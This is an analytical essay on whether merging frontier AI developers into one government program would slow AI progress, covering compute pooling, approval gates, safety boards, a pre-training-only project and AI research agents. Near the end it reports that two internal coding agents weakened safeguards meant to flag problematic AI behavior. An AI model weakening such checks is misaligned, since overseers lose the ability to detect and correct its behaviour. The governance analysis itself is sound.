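Merging the teams would speed up the program at first, even under a director who wanted to slow down, because it pools their chips. If teams A, B and C each have enough chips for a training run of a certain size, the program can combine those chips on its first day for a run three times as large, without buying any more.

### The head start from pooled chips

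Suppose k equal developers merge, and the computing power behind the largest training runs was growing g-fold a year before they did. Compute pooling then gives the program at once what one company would have reached later on its own. The time saved is

years brought forward = ln k / ln g,

where ln is the natural logarithm. Three developers and fourfold growth give 0.8 years. If the director then lets growth fall to h-fold a year, the program's largest run stays ahead of the companies' old path for

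years ahead = ln k / (ln g − ln h).

With h = 2, that is about 1.6 years. A director could cut growth from fourfold to twofold on the first day and, a year and a half later, still have larger training runs than the separate companies would have had.

The research group Epoch AI tracks the chips, money and data that go into AI. Its *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that frontier training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 percent confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold. The head start shrinks as this growth rate, g, rises, because the companies would have reached the pooled total sooner anyway.

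| Growth before the merger | Years brought forward (k = 3) | Years ahead if growth falls to twofold |
|---|---|---|
| Fourfold | 0.79 | 1.58 |
| Fivefold | 0.68 | 1.20 |
| Sixfold | 0.61 | 1.00 |

Real developers have unequal amounts of compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) tentatively estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips. Anthropic probably had a million or more, and Elon Musk's xAI had 600,000 to 700,000. The three together had about twice as much as OpenAI alone, so k is closer to 2 than to 3. At fivefold growth, merging them would save about five months and keep the program ahead for about nine months.

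Anthropic has since agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data center, which holds about 300,000 H100-equivalents. Companies can evidently pool some chips by contract, and the more they do so, the less computing power a merger would add.

This arithmetic omits several factors. It assumes every chip is available for one training run, but many are used to serve customers. The chips also come from Nvidia, Google and Amazon and sit in many places, so combining them for a single run would be difficult. Even then, three times the computing power doesn't make a model three times as good. Shared techniques would lengthen the head start, while bureaucracy, which Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* lists among the drawbacks of a centralized project, would shorten it.

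The director also can't bring growth down to twofold just by ordering fewer buildings. Epoch AI says a gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build, so most of those opening in the program's first two years would already be under construction when it started. The director would have to leave new chips idle or use them for other work.

The simplest remedy would be to cap the largest training run at the size the biggest company had planned before the merger. That would cancel the head start from pooling chips without cutting anyone's budget. But the leaders of a program founded to beat China would struggle to justify using three companies' chips to train a model no larger than one company had planned to train alone.

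### Who controls the chips and the money

When the director stops a training run, its chips become free for other work, and OpenAI has published unusually good evidence of what happens next. On August 7, 2026, it restricted work on its Astra model to more secure environments. In the reinforcement learning work analyzed in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the chips assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent over the following week, while those assigned to other models rose by 17.2 percent. The increase offset about 85 percent of the drop. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the chips, and that total use fell by only about 2 percent.

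This wasn't a failure, because OpenAI was trying to secure one model, not to use fewer chips. But a director who halts a model by name should expect the same result. To slow the frontier, the director needs *control of all large-scale computing power*, including chips that the merged companies never owned. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-supplied developers probably had less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Two signs of control would be a register of every large cluster in the country and a fall in total training in the week after a halt. If A's computing use drops and B's rises by nearly as much, the director has slowed A but not the frontier.

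It also matters whether *any developers remain outside the program*. An outside company could hire a paused team's researchers and give the program a reason to hurry again. In the economists' merger model, outsiders speed up when their competitors combine. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) suggests that a president might use the Defense Production Act to reserve so much computing power for the project that nobody else could train a frontier model. It is contested whether the act would allow this without Congress or the courts, and it wouldn't reach foreign developers. An observer could track how far the best outside model trails the program's best, and whether the gap shrinks during pauses.

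With *one source of funds*, a team that loses an argument can't turn to another customer the way Glushko did when he refused to build engines for the Moon rocket and kept building them for missiles. The test is how much of each team's money, staff and chips arrives without the director's approval. A line in a spending bill that names team B would be a bad sign. Because of the soft budget constraint, a single source of funds is more useful for pausing teams than for closing them.

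*Secure funding during a pause* makes a team less afraid to report a problem, and stockpile stewardship is the nearest precedent. For an AI team, the promise would have to cover both salaries and its place in the queue for the next large run. A year after the first halt, anyone with access to the accounts could check whether the promise was kept by comparing the paused team's staff and chips with those of the teams that kept working. If team B reported a fault and then lost staff or chips, teams A and C will have noticed and may be less willing to report their own faults.

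### Teams, prizes and the people who check

When a program has *few teams with the same goal*, fewer people could lose the next large training run to a rival. In the race model, five teams skimp on safety more than two do, and Thor and Jupiter showed that a second team can keep its project alive even when the president wants only one missile. A fair measure is the number of designs competing for the next run.

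But closing duplicate teams saves effort, as Google hoped when it merged its laboratories. Closing them therefore slows frontier AI development only if the director uses the saved effort for longer checks or leaves it unused.

*Prizes that do not reward being first* give teams less reason to hurry, as in the tournament model. The 2007 warhead competition rewarded caution instead. An outsider could learn a lot about what a program rewards from a list of who received promotions and extra chips after each large run. If the fastest team won every time, the others would conclude that speed was rewarded, whatever the director had told them about safety.

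*Assessors who do not depend on the teams* give the director a second account of what a model can do. In 2026 the AI evaluation group METR spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR looked at internal performance data and interviewed roughly 15 employees. That is far more access than outsiders usually get. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

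METR can disagree with Anthropic in public, as it did in May when it wrote that the research section of an Anthropic risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). But readers of the November assessment can't check most of what it was based on. A merger would remove the reason for hiding results from OpenAI, but military secrecy might become a new reason to hide them. Relevant questions include who pays the assessors, who can dismiss them, whether they choose their own tests on unreleased models, and whether they have ever delayed a run.

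*Approval gates* stop work unless someone approves it. Without a gate, someone has to notice a danger, win an argument and order a halt while the run continues. Nuclear tests, for example, did not go ahead unless the president approved them. For AI, useful evidence would include a list of refusals, chip records from the days after each one, and a count of runs just below the size that needs approval. If no run has ever been refused, the teams may be very careful, or the approval may be a formality.

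Gates and control of the chips most directly affect speed, because they can stop work even when the teams want to continue. The other features mostly affect how hard the teams resist and how honest they are about what they find. Without gates, a program of friendly, well-paid researchers could still go at full speed if they all agreed to.

### Seven safety features

Hastings-Woodhouse interviewed experts on AI safety and governance and proposed seven features for a government project to build AGI, without taking a position on whether such a project is a good idea.

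Technical teams would first report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, such as every quarter. They would also report whenever a model showed one of a list of dangerous abilities, and each time *effective compute* (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) grew by a set amount. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that OpenAI's safety framework called for new tests at every doubling, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold one. With training compute growing fivefold a year, the tests would be due about every five, ten and thirteen months, or sooner with better algorithms. A merger of three equal developers would trigger OpenAI's rule on the first day, but not necessarily the other two.

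Urgent warnings would travel on a system like CRITIC, which American intelligence agencies set up in 1959. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Staff who disagreed with a decision would be able to take it to a panel, where a stand-in would speak for them to keep them anonymous.

The rules for pauses are the boldest part. Any member of the technical staff who suspected an extreme and imminent danger could order an immediate halt to a training run. One designated person would carry out the order and have no contact with the model, in case it could manipulate people. Longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people, up to the project's board. The president could also order a halt.

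Hastings-Woodhouse worries that saboteurs could abuse the power to halt a run, and offers a milder version in which staff may only request a pause. Rivalry between teams could also lead to misuse. If B's researchers could halt A's run, some might be quicker to call A's model dangerous when the two teams were competing for chips. Letting only a team's own staff and independent testers halt its runs would avoid this.

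Each model would also have to pass checkpoints before and after pre-training (the long first stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data), before the project used it internally, and before it got access to new systems, data or computing power. At each checkpoint, the team would present a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that continuing is safe enough. A supermajority of the board would have to approve it.

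Suppose the board has five members, four must agree, and each independently approves a typical case 80 percent of the time. A model then passes any one checkpoint 74 percent of the time, but passes all four checkpoints without delay only 30 percent of the time. With a simple majority, it would pass all four 79 percent of the time. But if a president in a hurry appointed members who each approve 95 percent of cases, a model would pass all four 91 percent of the time even under the four-vote rule. These numbers are invented, and real board members would influence one another, but the example still suggests that appointments could matter more than the voting rule.

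The board would consist of civilian experts, and an act of Congress would set its powers. Hastings-Woodhouse models its membership on the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, whose members need Senate confirmation and no more than three of whom can belong to the same party. That board can only give advice, which the Energy Department may reject, but the AI board's decisions would be binding, like those of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

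An audit team, perhaps under a special inspector general, would look for weaknesses in the project's safety practices. A group separate from the people who manage the risks would estimate the chance of a catastrophe at each checkpoint. The separation is meant to stop the risk managers from skewing the estimates to fit decisions they have already made.

Two more bodies would deal with foreign countries. One would track China's progress and plan for crises, separately from the teams building AI, so that nobody could exaggerate a foreign threat to justify working faster, as Soviet missile designers did. The other, perhaps at Sandia, would develop ways to verify an international agreement, including controls built into the chips. Both would help a director who wants to pause but doesn't know what China is doing.

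The last feature is a plan for research done by AI, with a hard limit on how much it may speed the project up.

Hastings-Woodhouse admits that nobody can yet write a convincing safety case for a model much more advanced than today's. A project that followed the rules would therefore have to stop and wait for better science, and the proposal accepts this. But the project might not follow them. Forethought points out that checks inside a single project are easier to abandon because they are a matter of policy, not competitive survival. An act of Congress would be harder to set aside than a director's memo, but Congress can amend its own acts, and a president can leave seats on a board empty.

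The design also barely addresses the ambitions of the people inside the program. It recommends separate teams for different approaches to safety research, but it doesn't specify how many teams should compete to build the main model, how they should be paid, or what happens to a team's money while the board considers its case.

### A project that only trains the base model

Another proposal would centralize much less. A "Pre-Training Project" would be the only Western body allowed to increase the effective compute used in pre-training. It would also assess its models for catastrophic risks and do any later training that pre-training or risk assessment required, including training agents for AI research, but it would be forbidden to do anything else.

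More than five private companies would then build on its models. The companies would adapt the models to particular uses (*fine-tuning*), connect them to tools, turn them into products, sell access, and test their safety for each use.

The arrangement's main purpose is to limit the project's power. Because the project would have no products, it couldn't charge monopoly prices, lobby politicians or design products for its own benefit. The arrangement would also end the race among Western developers to pre-train the largest model, and ending that race could slow frontier AI development.

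How much a merged program would slow depends on where progress comes from. Epoch AI's index of model capabilities has risen by 14 points a year at the frontier since OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Developers get much of that improvement from reinforcement learning, which comes after pre-training. If the program limited only pre-training and the companies could do as much reinforcement learning as they liked, five or more of them would race to produce the most capable version of the same base model. To slow that race, the program would have to control all large training runs, and the companies would then be more like app developers than AI laboratories.

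The companies would also lobby permanently for the next model, because each would have customers asking for something better and all of them would have to ask the same supplier for it. But they could keep selling products during a pause in pre-training, so they wouldn't lose all their income.

| Feature | Seven safety features | Pre-Training Project |
|---|---|---|
| Control of all large computing power | Possible through the Defense Production Act, though contested | Covers pre-training only |
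| No developers left outside | One project, apart from foreign rivals | More than five companies keep improving its models |
| One source of funds | Not specified | Not specified for the project, and private investors fund the companies |
| Few teams with the same goal | Not specified for the main model | One team for pre-training, many for later work |
| Prizes not tied to being first | Not specified | Companies still profit from being first |
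| Independent assessors | Board, auditors and a risk team | Close monitoring, but by whom is open |
| Gates | At least four for each model | A safety assessment, with no stated power to refuse |
| Secure funding during a pause | Not specified | Companies can keep selling existing products |

Neither design alone would be enough to slow a program whose teams were determined to beat each other. The two could be combined by having a board with binding checkpoints oversee a project that only pre-trains. This would still leave the gaps in the middle of the table, which a director could fill without new institutions by deciding how many teams to keep and what to reward.

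### When AI agents do much of the research

Both designs assume that people do most of the research, and that is becoming less true. In November 2026 OpenAI published figures on its coding agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October the agents finished, without human help, 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours the figure rose from 13 to 35 percent. Success rates ranged from 79 percent for watching training runs for problems to 25 percent for writing the code that runs models for users. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so the figures don't measure ability alone.

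The median researcher's agents used $2,400 of computing a day at list prices, which comes to $600,000 over 250 working days. That is well below OpenAI's average stock award of $1.5 million. At the 90th percentile, a researcher's agents used $23,000 a day, or about $5.8 million over 250 days. OpenAI's own costs are lower than list prices, but computing for its heaviest users may already cost more than their pay.

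OpenAI also asked researchers what they would give up to keep their agents. The median answer was 30 percent of their team's computing power or 40 percent of its staff. If these answers are accurate, losing a given share of computing power would hurt a team more than losing the same share of staff. People are bad at answering hypothetical questions, but the answers suggest that a director who controls chips has more control over research than one who controls hiring.

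Staff careers might therefore matter less to the pace of a merged program. If 20 researchers left team B for a start-up, B's agents would remain. Outside job offers would threaten the program less. Resignations in protest would too, so researchers who want more caution would lose some influence. The leaders of A, B and C would still want to win, but they would put more effort into getting chips for their agents and less into recruiting.

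OpenAI reported in September that people still set its research priorities and decided whether to scale up, pause or release a system. More than half of the agents' successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

Agents also weaken a pause that covers only large training runs. Lorica reports that METR tentatively estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, with AI help accounting for about 80 percent of the acceleration. The estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on the benchmarks, and the main estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. If agents doubled the pace of research that needs no large run, researchers would produce as many ideas in a three-month pause as they previously did in six months, and the first run after the pause would use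 them all. Any limit on the agents' work during a pause would have to leave them free to do safety research.

More people would also want to shorten tests, because testing would take up a larger share of the time needed to produce each model. If a new model takes six months to develop and one month for people to test, a team that skipped the tests could produce models 17 percent faster. If agents cut development to three months and testing still takes one, skipping the tests would make the team 33 percent faster.

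Agents could do some of the checking, but OpenAI disclosed in October that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behavior. Hastings-Woodhouse gives the example of a thirtyfold speed-up, which could require 30 times as many hours of human review, or more. No program could hire that many reviewers, which is the reason for a hard limit on the speed-up.

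### What to measure in the first two years

Whether the merged program is slower depends partly on the baseline. The table compares the largest training run under three assumptions, with a single company's largest run before the merger set to 1. The merged program pools three equal developers and then doubles each year.

| | At the merger | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate companies, fivefold growth | 1 | 5 | 25 |
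| Separate companies, 2.5-fold growth | 1 | 2.5 | 6.25 |
| Merged program | 3 | 6 | 12 |

Compared with the trend since 2020, the program is slightly ahead after one year but far behind after two, so anyone reviewing it at twelve months would wrongly conclude that it isn't slower. If the trend is slower, the program is still almost twice as far along as the trend after two years.

The slower trend is plausible. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has been growing 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI and Anthropic have grown faster by taking a larger share of the world's chips. In Epoch AI's illustration, two companies that together start with a fifth of the world's chips and quadruple their stock each year, while the world's stock triples, would have about 80 percent within five years. After that, they could grow only about as fast as chip production. A merger just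 before then would seem to have caused a slowdown that was coming anyway.

Someone outside the program should therefore write down a forecast with a range before the merger begins, and keep it fixed. It should estimate how fast the companies would progress if they stayed separate under whatever regulation seemed likely, since that is the realistic alternative. Progress in China could serve as a weak check, because China might speed up in response to the merger.

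Computing power measures only effort, so the assessors would also need a measure of progress. They could keep a secret set of tests and run it every few months on the program's best models, including those it never releases, which a count of releases would miss.

A merged program could state its baseline as exactly as Anthropic and METR do, and Anthropic's rule could serve as a model. Anthropic checks whether progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and whether AI, rather than extra computing power, plausibly explains the difference, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). METR used the period from March 2024 to October 2025 for its own comparison, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

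Whether a merged program counts as slower would depend heavily on the period chosen for comparison. Suppose the frontier used to advance by 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, and agents would have doubled that to 28 if the companies had stayed separate. A merged program that advanced by 20 points a year would be faster than the old trend but slower than the separate companies would have been. METR's range is too wide for anyone to say with confidence which rate to expect, so the forecast should include several.

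The program should also record how many days each team stopped and why, how long the chips kept running after a credible warning, and what they were used for next. If the director halts one team in the first year, the most informative follow-up would be to check whether total frontier training fell and whether that team still got its turn at the next large run.
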